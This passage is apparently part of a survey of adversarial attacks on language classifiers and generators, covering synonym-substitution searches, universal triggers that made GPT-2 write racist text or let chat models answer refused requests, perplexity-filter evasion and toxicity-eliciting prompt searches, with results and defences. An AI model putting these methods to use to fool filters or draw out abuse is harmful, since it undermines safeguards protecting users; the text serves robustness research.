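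In the published pseudocode, the similarity filter compares each new version of the text with the version before it, not with the original. This matters more for longer texts. A program that changes ten words can pass the filter ten times and still end up with a text much less similar to the original than the threshold suggests.

### What TextFooler did to BERT

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each collection. These are the results for BERT:

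| Texts | Average length | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (MR) | 20 words | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| News topics (AG News) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Genuine or fake news? | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
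| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

Older networks did worse. A convolutional network, which detects telling phrases a few words long, got all the long film reviews wrong after TextFooler changed an average of 3.5% of the words. Accuracy stayed highest on fake news because the attack could easily make a genuine article look fake to the classifier but could seldom make a fake one look genuine.

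The altered news stories had an average similarity of only 0.57 to the originals. The filter's step-by-step comparison may partly explain this. When Jin and colleagues removed the filter, BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences fell further, to 6.2%, and the attack needed 131 queries instead of 166. In one of their examples, a review calls some animated faces "very expressive". TextFooler changed "expressive" to "affective" with the filter and to "diction" without it. The filter kept out the worse word, but a critic would be unlikely to write "affective" either.

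Ranking words by deleting each in turn takes one query per word, and it seems to help mainly by finding attacks that change fewer words. When Jin and colleagues chose words at random and changed the same share of the text, BERT still got 68.3% of film-review sentences right, compared with 11.5% under the ranked attack. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) set no such limit on the number of changes. In one of its tests on film-review sentences, the ranking barely changed the attack's success rate (54.0%, against 53.4% for a random order). On longer reviews, the random order needed to change more words (11.2% against 9.4%).

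The altered texts did not transfer well between models. The convolutional network still correctly classified 84.1% of the long film reviews that fooled BERT. Altered sentence pairs transferred better, with two other models classifying 58.2% and 54.6% of them correctly. An attacker who wants to fool a particular review classifier would therefore do better to query that classifier than to prepare texts on a different one.

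### Where the replacement words come from

The most obvious source of synonyms is a thesaurus such as WordNet, a large hand-built database that groups English synonyms by sense. But WordNet lists no synonyms for many words, including most names, and only a few for others. In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) instead used HowNet, whose compilers described more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 basic units of meaning, called sememes. Zang and colleagues let one word replace another if any sense of the first had the same sememes as any sense of the second. This gives the attacker more choice, but the matching sense may not be the one used in the sentence.

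Counter-fitted embeddings offer a neighbour for almost any common word. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) introduced the method, which moves a word towards its synonyms. As *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) explains, it also tries to keep the word's other neighbours close to it. But each word has a single embedding for all its senses, so a neighbour may match the wrong sense. In one failure that Jin and colleagues report, "testify" replaces "shows" in a sentence about a man who shows someone ransom money.

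Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *SemAttack*, dealt with this by giving a word a different embedding in each sentence. They ran up to 100 Wikipedia sentences per word through BERT and stored the resulting embeddings. The nearest neighbours of "experienced" include "skilled" and "trained" in "experienced sales rep", but "encountered" and "saw" in "what I've experienced here".

Masked language models take context into account more directly. BERT was trained to fill gaps in sentences, so an attacker can blank out a word and use BERT to suggest replacements. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) does this to avoid replacements that match the wrong sense of a word, such as "broke" for "poor" in a complaint about poor restaurant service. But BERT fills the gap without using the blanked word, so its suggestions can change the meaning. Both "good" and "bad" are likely in "the food was ___" because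 people use them in much the same contexts.

The search then makes the problem worse by favoring antonyms. Suppose that BERT proposes "great", "tasty" and "bad" as replacements for "good", and that a review classifier gives the three resulting sentences probabilities of 0.97, 0.96 and 0.04 of being positive. The attacker's program searches for a word that flips the label, so it selects "bad". The classifier has labeled the new sentence correctly, but the program records an error. A good classifier's output changes sharply when the meaning is reversed, so any antonym on the list has a good chance of being selected.

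Garg and Ramakrishnan recognised the problem and rejected edited sentences whose encoder similarity to the original was below 0.8. They also required replacement words to have the same part of speech as the originals, but this doesn't rule out swapping "good" for "bad". These filters still let through some large changes of meaning. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) ran BAE on film reviews, and it changed a "powerful" piece of filmmaking to a "short" one and "tears" to "greed".

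*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) tested how much BAE depends on such replacements. When the paper also required the old and new words to have similar embeddings, BAE's success rate fell almost to zero. Some of the attacks this ruled out may have been acceptable, because two words can be interchangeable in one sentence without being similar in general. But such a large fall suggests that BAE rarely succeeded with near-synonyms.

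In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) left the original word in place when they used BERT to generate alternatives. They point out that if one blanks out "cat" in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well. With "cat" still visible, BERT's suggestions depend partly on it. Leaving the word in place also saves computing time, because a single run of BERT produces candidates for every position. The method does not reliably separate synonyms from antonyms, so for reviews the attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms.

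BERT-Attack reduced accuracy slightly more than TextFooler on most tasks, and changed fewer words. On AG News, it cut BERT's accuracy to 10.6% by changing 15.4% of the words, using 213 queries. TextFooler cut it to 12.5% by changing 22.0% of the words, using 357 queries. The difference in words changed was greatest on fake news, where BERT-Attack changed 1.1% and TextFooler 11.7%. TextFooler did better on the second sentences of SNLI pairs, which average eight words.

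BAE can also insert words, which keeps all of the original text. Insertions alone reduced BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences from 85.3% to 32.1%, replacements alone to 44.1%, and both at the same position to 19.2%. The encoder's average similarity score was higher with both kinds of edit (0.917) than with replacements alone (0.871), but human raters mostly found the texts with both less natural. Garg and Ramakrishnan concluded that the score is a poor substitute for asking people.

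### Greedy, genetic and swarm searches

TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE choose the change at one position before moving to the next, so they can miss changes that work only in combination. Genetic and particle swarm searches work on many versions of a text at once.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) describes a genetic attack that began with 60 copies of a text, each with one word replaced. The program measured how strongly the target model favoured the wrong label for each copy. It then picked pairs of copies at random, with the most successful more likely to be picked, and combined each pair into a new text by taking each word from one copy or the other at random. It then replaced one more word in the new text. Within 20 rounds, the attack fooled a film-review classifier on 97% of reviews, changing 14.7% of the words on average. A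 simpler search that made the same kind of replacement one after another succeeded on 52%. For pairs of sentences, the genetic attack succeeded 70% of the time, since a nine-word sentence offers few words to change.

The particle swarm search of Zang and colleagues is modeled on flocks of birds. Each "particle" is a version of the text, and the program stores the best version each particle has reached and the best any particle has reached. In each round, a particle may copy words from its own best version and from the group's best. Early in the search it copies more from its own, which keeps the versions varied, and later it copies more from the group's. The program also replaces words at random to keep adding new ones.

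Looser rules about acceptable words can make a search look better than it is, so Yoo and colleagues ran several searches under identical rules. The table gives the searches' success rates against BERT on 1,000 Yelp reviews, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets. In each column, an automatic similarity score had to reach 0.9.

| Search | Words from counter-fitted embeddings | Words from HowNet | Words from WordNet |
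|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words ranked once by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) |
| Greedy, every position tried again after each change | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Beam search, keeping eight texts | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) | 67.3% (9,674) |
| Genetic | 37.6% (5,098) | 89.3% (11,015) | 62.1% (8,257) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) | 74.9% (28,971) |

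The swarm did best in every column, but it used about 100 times as many queries as the ranked greedy search. The genetic search did worse than the fuller greedy search and used more queries. The source of substitute words made a bigger difference than the search method. With the ranked greedy search, switching from counter-fitted embeddings to HowNet raised the success rate by 58 percentage points. Part of that gap arose because only the embedding column had an extra rule requiring each pair of words to have similar embeddings.

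One of the two greedy searches needs far more queries because it retests every remaining word after each replacement. For a 20-word review with 50 options per word, that could take 50 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) = 10,500 queries. The other search ranks the words once, using 20 queries, and then makes a single pass of 1,000 trials, for a total of 1,020.

GAversary, Singh and colleagues' attack of June 2026, has the same problem of comparison. It uses a genetic search that picks words at random and chooses replacements that fit the four words on either side. On film-review sentences, it reduced BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%, while BAE reduced it to 36.5%. On AG News, GAversary reduced accuracy from 95.1% to 73.2%, and BAE reduced it to 81.6%.

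But GAversary lacks BAE's part-of-speech filter and minimum sentence similarity. It also changed 20.7% of the words in the film-review sentences, compared with 13.7% for BAE, and made about twice as many queries. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement came from the genetic search. Some of the edits replaced "the" with "per" or one Australian city with another. The targets were BERT and two older kinds of network, so the results are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

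### When greedy search is provably close to the best

Finding the best set of words to change is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) asked when a greedy search is still guaranteed to come close to the best result.

Let f(S) be the highest score for the wrong label that an attacker can reach by changing only the words at the positions in a set S. The function is submodular if, for every set A contained in a larger set B and every position x outside B,

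f(A ∪ {x}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {x}) − f(B).

Changing a word raises the score by the same amount or less once the attacker has changed other words. If changing "truly" in the original review raises the score by 0.30, the same change can add at most 0.30 once "wonderful" has been changed.

This is enough to give a guarantee for an attacker who may change m words. Write G for the greatest possible gain and g for what the greedy search has gained so far. Changing the m best positions as well would add at least G − g. Because returns diminish, at least one of those positions must add (G − g)/m by itself, and the greedy search takes the largest gain available. So each step closes at least 1/m of the remaining gap. After m steps, the gap is at most

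(1 − 1/m)^m × G.

That is 25% of G for two changes, 33% for five, and never more than 1/e, or about 37%. The greedy search therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain.

A guarantee of 63% of the best possible gain does not ensure a successful attack. Suppose the best edits would raise the probability of the wrong label from 0.10 to 0.70. The greedy search is guaranteed to gain only 0.38, which could leave the probability at 0.48 and the label unchanged. The guarantee does not apply if two changes add 0.01 each when made separately but 0.50 together, because the function is then not submodular.

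Lei and colleagues say that f is submodular for two kinds of network. The first is a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and carries a summary forward. The summary must be a single number, whereas real recurrent networks carry hundreds. The weights on the summary must be positive, and the activation function (the curve applied at each step) must rise more and more slowly.

The second is a simplified convolutional network. Each of its filters adds up the evidence in each short window of text and passes on only the highest total. The windows must not overlap, the final weights must not be negative, and the attacker may use only replacements that raise every filter's output.

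These conditions do not seem sufficient when a window holds more than one word. Suppose that all totals start at 0, that changing word 1 adds 1 to the first window's total, as does changing word 2, and that changing word 3 adds 1.5 to the second window's total. After a change to word 3, the highest total is 1.5, and changing word 1 as well does not raise it. But if the attacker has changed words 2 and 3, changing word 1 raises the first window's total to 2, and so raises the highest total by 0.5. Changing word 1 therefore adds more when word 2 has also been changed, which submodularity forbids. Returns do diminish in the simplest case, when each window covers one word and each word has one possible replacement.

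Neither theorem covers BERT. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers may be approximately submodular, since greedy search did nearly as well as methods that need more computation. With words from HowNet, for instance, greedy search fooled BERT on 78.6% of film-review sentences, and the swarm search fooled it on 82.4%. But the swarm search may miss successful edits too, so the comparison does not show how close either search came to the best possible result. TextFooler is further from the theory than an ordinary greedy search because it ranks the words once instead of measuring the gains again after each change.

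### Attacks that language models write

Replacing whole sentences lets an attacker try edits that word-by-word searches never reach. Lei and colleagues used a program to paraphrase some sentences before changing individual words. On business reviews, changing up to 10% of the words fooled a recurrent classifier about 5% of the time. Paraphrasing up to 60% of the sentences beforehand raised the success rate to almost 60%.

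Large language models can now do all of this from written instructions. In *Advancing text adversarial example generation using large language models*, Madrueño, Fernández-Isabel and colleagues (2025) prompt a model to paraphrase a review, then to edit the words that most affect the classifier's prediction by substituting a synonym, misspelling the word or inserting a neutral word beside it. On two review tasks, the method deceived the target models 29% to 85% more often than the best earlier methods tested and preserved meaning about as well. These gains are relative, so an 85% gain could raise a success rate from 40% to 74% or from 10% to 18.5%.

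Brucker's *Imperceptible Black-box Adversarial Perturbations* describes SCALA, a synonym attack from 2025, and reports that large language models remained vulnerable to it after fine-tuning (further training for a specific task). The post gives no success rates.

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, August 2026) applied the idea to question answering. Many chatbots look up relevant passages and answer from those. Sharma and colleagues kept the passages fixed and changed only the wording of the question. An attack succeeded if the model answered the original question faithfully but gave an answer to the reworded one that the passages did not support. They also counted refusals to answer as failures.

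The reworded question had to mean the same as the original, which Sharma and colleagues defined as each implying the other. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, judged whether this held and whether the answers were faithful. In the attack called SECA, one language model proposes new wordings, another rejects those that change the meaning, and a third scores the answers. The search keeps the wording that produces the worst answer. These are its success rates against five commercial models, with 100 questions per collection:

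| Model | Financial documents (FailSafeQA) | General topics (ANAH-v2) | Deliberately false passages (FaithEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16.0% | 14.0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 25.0% | 22.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.0% | 24.0% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5-chat | 16.3% | 10.0% | 56.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 51.1% | 40.0% | 57.1% |

The high figures in the last column come from FaithEval, whose passages deliberately contradict common knowledge. A model that ignores the passage and gives the true answer therefore counts as hallucinating. This is a fault in a system that should report what a document says, but it is different from inventing a falsehood. The first two columns are better evidence about ordinary use, and their rates are mostly between 10% and 25%.

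Sharma and colleagues had two people check 150 examples. Each person's chance-corrected agreement with the automatic judge (where 1 is perfect) was 0.80 and 0.86 on whether an answer was faithful, but 0.68 and 0.64 on whether the two questions meant the same thing. Some successful attacks may therefore have changed the question's meaning in a way a person would notice.

Rewriting the whole question worked better than replacing single tokens. Against five small open models, a version of GCG limited to replacements suggested by BERT succeeded in 0% to 27% of cases, even though it had access to gradients. A version of SECA that used the models' output probabilities succeeded in 15% to 61%. Larger models in the Llama family answered more of the original questions faithfully but were not consistently harder to attack.

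All five commercial models were compact or non-reasoning, and Sharma and colleagues leave open whether larger reasoning models fail in the same way. Answering questions also differs from classifying texts. Neither their results nor Singh and colleagues' can show how well a leading model of late 2026 would resist these attacks when classifying spam or reviews.

### Similarity thresholds and query budgets

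A successful query-only attack shows that someone without the model's weights could have found the altered text. However, the success rate depends on how similar the altered text must be to the original and how many queries are allowed, both of which the experimenter chooses.

The five-word review shows how the minimum similarity and the query budget can change the result even when the classifier stays the same. With a minimum similarity of 0.70 instead of 0.80, the program would have accepted "unreal" and stopped after changing one word. With a minimum of 0.95, it would have rejected "splendid" and continued from "marvellous", which barely affected the classifier. With a budget of eight queries, it would have run out before trying any replacement for "truly", and the experimenter would have recorded a failure.

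The threshold's effect is just as clear in real experiments. When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's constraints until readers on average agreed that the edits preserved meaning, its success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on each of three review collections. *BERT is Robust!* made the filter compare every version with the original text, raised the thresholds and trained the classifier on additional altered data, which cut the success rate from 85.0% to 16.1% in one test and from 90.5% to 13.7% in another. Most of TextFooler's original successes therefore depended on edits that stricter constraints would have ruled out.

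A strict threshold can also hide real errors, because an automatic score may reject edits that readers would accept. A low success rate may mean only that the search stopped too early. Yoo and colleagues found that, on reviews, greedy searches with ranked words performed better when few queries were allowed, but fuller greedy and beam searches did better as the query limit rose. A comparison at a single limit can therefore favour either type of search.

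If a company hides its filter's confidence scores, TextFooler can't rank words, but other attacks are still possible. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes an attack that needs only the predicted label. It replaces up to 30% of the words with random synonyms until the label changes. It then restores the original words one at a time, starting with those that bring the text closest to the original, as long as the classifier still gives the wrong label. Finally, it runs a genetic search starting from the resulting text.

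## Triggers that work on any input, and inputs that produce toxic text

HotFlip, TextFooler and most of the other attacks described so far need a new search for every text, while a universal trigger needs only one search in total. The attacker uses a sample of texts to find a short token sequence, then adds the same sequence to any other text without further access to the model. People who could not have run the search can copy the sequence. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, found such triggers for classifiers, for models that answer questions, and for GPT-2, a text generator OpenAI released in 2019.

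### One search over many texts

Write t for the trigger, x for a text from a collection D, and ỹ for the label that the attacker wants the model f to give. The loss L is low when the model is confident of that label. The search looks for the trigger that minimises

average over x in D of L(ỹ, f(t; x)),

where t; x means the trigger followed by the text.

The program starts by putting a filler trigger such as "the the the" in front of every text in a small batch. It calculates the gradient at each position of the trigger, averages it over the batch, and uses the average in HotFlip's estimate for every word in the vocabulary. HotFlip ranks the word with the highest estimate first because its loss measures the error on the correct label. Here the loss measures how far the model is from choosing the wrong label, so the program ranks the word with the lowest estimate first.

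A word that works very well on one text can lose to a word that works moderately well on all of them. Suppose a batch contains three positive reviews, and two candidate words would change the loss for "negative" as follows:

| Candidate | Review 1 | Review 2 | Review 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word A | −2.0 | +0.5 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Word B | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 |

An attack on the first review alone would choose word A, but the universal search prefers word B.

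The program then builds the trigger from left to right with a beam search. For each position, it measures the actual loss on the batch with each of perhaps 20 top candidates and keeps the best few partial triggers. It repeats this on new batches until the trigger stops improving.

Wallace and colleagues found that measuring several candidates per position greatly improved the triggers. Keeping several partial triggers at once made little or no difference against classifiers but helped a lot against models that answer questions. Searches from different starting points ended with similar losses, so a model probably has many triggers that work about equally well.

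### Results on classifiers in 2019

The first target was a recurrent network that labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Wallace and colleagues barred the search from using words in a list of sentiment terms, since putting "amazing" in front of a bad review would change its meaning. The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding these three words to the front of positive reviews cut the network's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A different trigger cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers were more effective. One word reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and ten words reduced it to 13%.

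The original review is intact, and the three added words express no opinion of the film. Readers would probably find them puzzling but still call the review positive, so the classifier's new answer is an error.

The effect is larger on models that compare two sentences, but the results are harder to interpret. These models decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither. Adding one word to the front of the second sentence cut accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.94% to 0.55%. The strongest single word, "nobody", reduced the accuracy of three models to 0.03%, 0.15% and 0.50%.

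But adding "nobody" can change the meaning. If a caption describes a man playing a guitar, "A man is playing an instrument" follows from it. "Nobody a man is playing an instrument" is ungrammatical, but a reader could reasonably take it as a denial, so a model that answered "contradiction" would not be clearly wrong. The word "championship" is better evidence because it does not negate the sentence, yet it reduced the three models' accuracy to 0.83%, 0.06% and 0.77%.

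The triggers lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 percentage points on pairs that really were contradictions, a much smaller effect. Wallace and colleagues linked this difference to patterns in the models' training data.

Wallace and colleagues also attacked models that answer a question by picking out a phrase from a paragraph. Here the trigger contained the attacker's chosen answer, such as "new york" for questions beginning with "where", and the search optimised the words around it. The model gave that answer to 46.7% of "where" questions. When they replaced "new york" with "los angeles" without running a new search, the model answered "los angeles" to 49.2%. Much of the trigger's effect therefore came from the surrounding words, not the particular answer.

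### From a wrong label to racist text

A text generator doesn't output a label that an attacker can change, so the attacker needs another way to define success. Wallace and colleagues targeted a kind of content rather than one exact sentence, because a good language model continues from whatever the user has written, and no single sentence fits every beginning. They collected racist texts as targets and searched for a trigger that would make GPT-2 more likely to produce texts like them.

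Write y for a target text, y_i for its i-th token, and p for the probability that the model gives to that token after reading the trigger, the user's text and the earlier tokens of y. The search minimises

average over y and x of Σ_i log(1 − p(y_i | t, x, y_1, …, y_{i−1})).

If the trigger raises the probability of one target token from 0.1 to 0.5, that token's term in the loss falls from −0.11 to −0.69. This loss changes fastest when a token is already likely, unlike the more common −log p, which changes fastest when a token is improbable. The search can therefore lower the loss a lot by making some target tokens nearly certain while neglecting others.

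The first version of the search used racist tweets as targets and other tweets as the user's text. Using thirty handwritten racist statements of about ten words each as the targets worked about as well, even when the search included no user text. An attacker therefore did not need a large collection of abusive text.

The search used the smallest public GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and returned a six-token trigger. Wallace and colleagues read 100 of the resulting outputs and found an explicitly racist statement in 63%. The same trigger produced such statements in 58% of outputs from the 345-million-parameter version. With samples of 100, a five-point difference could easily be chance.

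The trigger is mostly nonsense but includes a word for a racial group. The whole sequence clearly mattered, not just that word. When Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-2 only the word, 2 of 100 outputs were explicitly racist. Replacing it with the name of another group within the full trigger still led to abusive text. *Why Do Universal Adversarial Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* later proposed a geometric explanation based on attacks on the same small model.

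The input behind this result named a racial group in the middle of gibberish, and any reader would have seen that something was wrong. The result therefore does not show that harmless text can make a model racist.

### How far triggers transfer

An attacker without access to a model has to build triggers on another model and hope they transfer. Wallace and colleagues built their entailment triggers on two models, and a third model, which used a different kind of embedding, failed just as badly on them. Their question-answering triggers transferred less evenly. The "where" trigger succeeded 46.7% of the time on the model it was built on, but between 5.9% and 9.4% of the time on three others. The "why" trigger did better on one of the other models (49.7%) than on its own (31.6%). Building a trigger on two models at once often helped. For "where" questions, this raised the success rate on one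 outside model from 5.9% to 30.7%.

The models in each of these tests were trained on the same dataset, and the two versions of GPT-2 were also trained on the same web text, so they may have shared weaknesses. A trigger's success across such similar models is weak evidence that it will work on a model trained differently on other data.

Later work on chat models supports this caution. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested triggers meant to make models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. Across 13 open models, the triggers transferred poorly and inconsistently. Results depended heavily on how developers had trained a model to refuse. Models trained on comparisons between better and worse answers were extremely hard to break, even with triggers built directly on them. Models trained only to imitate good answers often refused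 harmful requests in ordinary use but complied when a trigger was added.

Meade and colleagues showed that a trigger that works on a few related models may not work on others. Their results do not overturn the 2019 measurements, because the two sets of results concern different tasks. "Universal" in Wallace and colleagues' title means that one trigger works on many texts given to the same model.

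### Triggers that read like ordinary language

A filter can catch a nonsense trigger by measuring perplexity, since language models assign such sequences very low probability. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, tried to evade such filters by searching for phrases that follow common grammatical patterns, such as an adverb followed by an adjective and a noun. They also subtracted 0.00005 times the phrase's perplexity from the score that the search maximised, so lowering perplexity by 20,000 raised the score as much as adding one unit of classifier loss.

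One of their best triggers was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". Such triggers cut a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 91% to as low as 4%. The phrase is grammatical, but it is also harshly negative. A review that opens with it and then praises the film is at best mixed, so a classifier that calls it negative has not clearly made a mistake. Wallace and colleagues had excluded sentiment words to avoid this problem.

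Arockiaraj and colleagues' simpler comparisons also suggest that much of the attack's effect came from the vocabulary. Adding "bad bad bad" cut accuracy to 38%. Three words drawn at random from the vocabulary and selected by their effect on the loss cut it to 11%, close to the 9% they got with Wallace and colleagues' gradient method. Retraining the classifier on texts with triggers added raised its accuracy under attack from 12% to 48%. It is hard to say how much higher a good classifier should score, because the triggers change the opinion the text expresses.

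An attacker has more options in a conversation, since a message can be fluent and relevant without repeating anything. In *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022) attacked a small version of DialoGPT, a chatbot built on GPT-2. They found single-word triggers with Wallace and colleagues' method. They then gave each word and the conversation so far to a dialogue model, which wrote a complete message. They scored ten such messages with toxicity classifiers and sent one as the third turn of the conversation.

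This made the attack text much more fluent. Under GPT-2, the original six-token triggers had a perplexity of about 10 million. Adding a fluency term to the search reduced this to about 10,000, and letting the dialogue model write the message reduced it to about 160, compared with about 39 for ordinary DialoGPT conversations.

Mehrabi and colleagues compared three rules for choosing among the ten messages. The scores below cover 100 conversations and come from Perspective API, a Google service that rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1.

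| Message sent by the attacker | Average score of the message | Average score of the reply | Highest score of any reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most toxic | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| The least toxic of those that counted as toxic | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| The least toxic of all | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.64 |

The most toxic messages drew the most toxic replies. Crowd workers judged about 20% of the replies to them toxic, roughly the same share as for the older, less fluent attacks. The least toxic messages were the least effective, though at least one of them drew a reply scoring above 0.5, the threshold for toxicity in this experiment.

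Mehrabi and colleagues call these attacks "imperceptible" because the messages fit the conversation. But the most successful messages were often rude, and answering rudeness with rudeness is a different problem from abusing a polite user. The researchers also tried to provoke the chatbot themselves and succeeded in about 10% of conversations, so ordinary users could do it without the automatic attack.

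Their defence checks the chatbot's reply with a classifier called Toxic-bert before sending it. If the reply is toxic, one program finds the word in the reply that most affected the classifier, and another finds the word in the user's message that contributed most to that word. The defence then blanks out the word in the message and has the chatbot reply again, repeating the process if necessary. Toxic-bert classified none of the final replies as toxic, and blanking out one word was usually enough.

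Changing the subject whenever a reply was toxic also removed every toxic reply, but raters found the new replies much less relevant. Blanking out the attacker's original trigger word removed only 75% of toxic replies to the most toxic messages and none of those to the least toxic. Other words that the dialogue model had written around the trigger often caused the toxic replies.

### Searching for the prompt and the reply together

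Mehrabi and colleagues began with triggers and filtered the messages that resulted. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, searched directly for a prompt that looks harmless and a toxic text with which the model completes it. Their algorithm is called ARCA, short for Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent. It chooses the prompt x and the output o together by maximising

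φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x).

The first term, φ, is high when the prompt is not toxic but the output is. The second term is high when the model is likely to produce that output after that prompt, and λ sets this term's weight.

The second term replaces a stricter requirement, that the model must write exactly o when it always picks its most probable next token. That requirement is either met or not, so it provides no gradient. A high probability of o is often enough to meet it in practice, and a probability above 0.5 guarantees it. The probability of o is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, none of which can exceed 1. If the product is above 0.5, every token's probability is also above 0.5, so no other token can be more likely at that position.

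ARCA changes one token at a time, in the prompt or the output. Earlier methods would rank the replacements for an output token by a single gradient, which measures how a token affects the tokens after it but not how likely the model was to write that token. The gradient of log p is therefore zero for the last token of the output, which has no tokens after it.

ARCA gets the probability of every possible next token directly from the model in a single forward pass. It uses gradients only to estimate each candidate's effect on later tokens, and averages them over several randomly chosen tokens so the estimate depends less on one starting point. It then calculates the exact score of the best candidates.

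For example, suppose ARCA is choosing the last word of an output and λ is 1. A harmless word has a probability of 0.30 of coming next and a toxicity of 0.001. An insult has a probability of 0.05 and a toxicity of 0.9. Their scores are

log 0.001 + log 0.30 = −8.1 and log 0.9 + log 0.05 = −3.1.

ARCA picks the insult, although the model would not yet write it. Later steps change the prompt to make the insult more likely.

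Jones and colleagues first tested their search method, ARCA, using fixed toxic phrases of one to three tokens from comments on online articles as targets. For three-token phrases that at least one method could make GPT-2 produce, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time. AutoPrompt, which builds on Wallace and colleagues' search, succeeded 29% of the time, and GBDA 4%. When the methods could also choose the toxic output, ARCA regularly found suitable pairs of inputs and outputs for both GPT-2 and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, while AutoPrompt found none.

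These pairs met a weak definition of "non-toxic". Jones and colleagues used a classifier to score each token by itself, and a prompt passed if every token had a toxicity below 0.01, so words that were harmless separately but insulting together could still pass. To get more readable prompts, they added a fluency term and started some prompts with a celebrity's name. One of these described a politician as "a disrespectful systematically", and GPT-2 added "racist bully". The prompt is still ungrammatical, and it is hostile enough that few readers would call it harmless.

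Jones and colleagues also took 100 three-token prompts that GPT-2 completed with toxic phrases and gave them to GPT-3, a much larger model from the same company. GPT-3 produced toxic text for only 20 of them, but that is still more than one would expect from arbitrary prompts.

### Rare toxicity and reliable toxicity

Most generators choose among likely tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce a clean reply on one run and a toxic one on another. A single toxic reply therefore does not show that the prompt caused it. Testing that requires running the prompt many times and comparing how often it produces toxic replies with how often other prompts do.

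In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) took 1,000 prompts from a standard collection of unfinished sentences and ran each one 100 times on two open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 1 billion. They used a classifier to label the outputs for toxicity. Most prompts never led to toxic text. On OLMo, 0.6% of all outputs were toxic.

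A few prompts stood out for how often they led to toxic output. One, a sentence that breaks off after "we suspect that Hillary might just be", did so in 19 of 100 runs on both OLMo and Llama. Another, about "a cute little girl and her piglet", did so in 26 runs on OLMo but only 2 on Llama.

If every prompt had a 0.6% chance of producing a toxic output on each run, about one prompt in eight would still produce two or more in 100 runs, so two toxic outputs are weak evidence about a prompt. But the probability that any of 1,000 prompts would produce 19 or more is far below one in a billion. Something in the prompts that did so made the classifier label their outputs "toxic" much more often.

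To find the words responsible, Goethals and colleagues replaced each word in turn with underscores and ran the prompt another 100 times. A word counted as an explanation if masking it reduced the toxic outputs to five or fewer. If too few single words met this test, they tried combinations. For the "Hillary" prompt on OLMo, masking "Hillary", "do" or "that" alone reduced the toxic outputs from 19 to 0. Masking any one of the other nine words left more than five.

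The role of the name is easy to understand, but "do" and "that" carry no hostility. Replacing them with an underscore may have broken up a sentence that invited an insult. The method shows that a word was necessary for the effect in that prompt. It doesn't show that the word is toxic or that replacing it with a synonym would remove the effect. In another test, new prompts built around words from the explanations led to toxic output 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for words taken at random from the worst prompts. Goethals and colleagues made only 100 prompts of each kind, so this difference could be due to chance.

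Both models in that experiment were base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training to follow instructions. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, compared two base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found large differences in "toxicity probability":

| Model | Non-toxic prompts, base | Non-toxic prompts, tuned | Toxic prompts, base | Toxic prompts, tuned |
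|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.33% | 2.58% | 98.75% | 62.79% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.67% | 4.67% | 99.50% | 79.26% |

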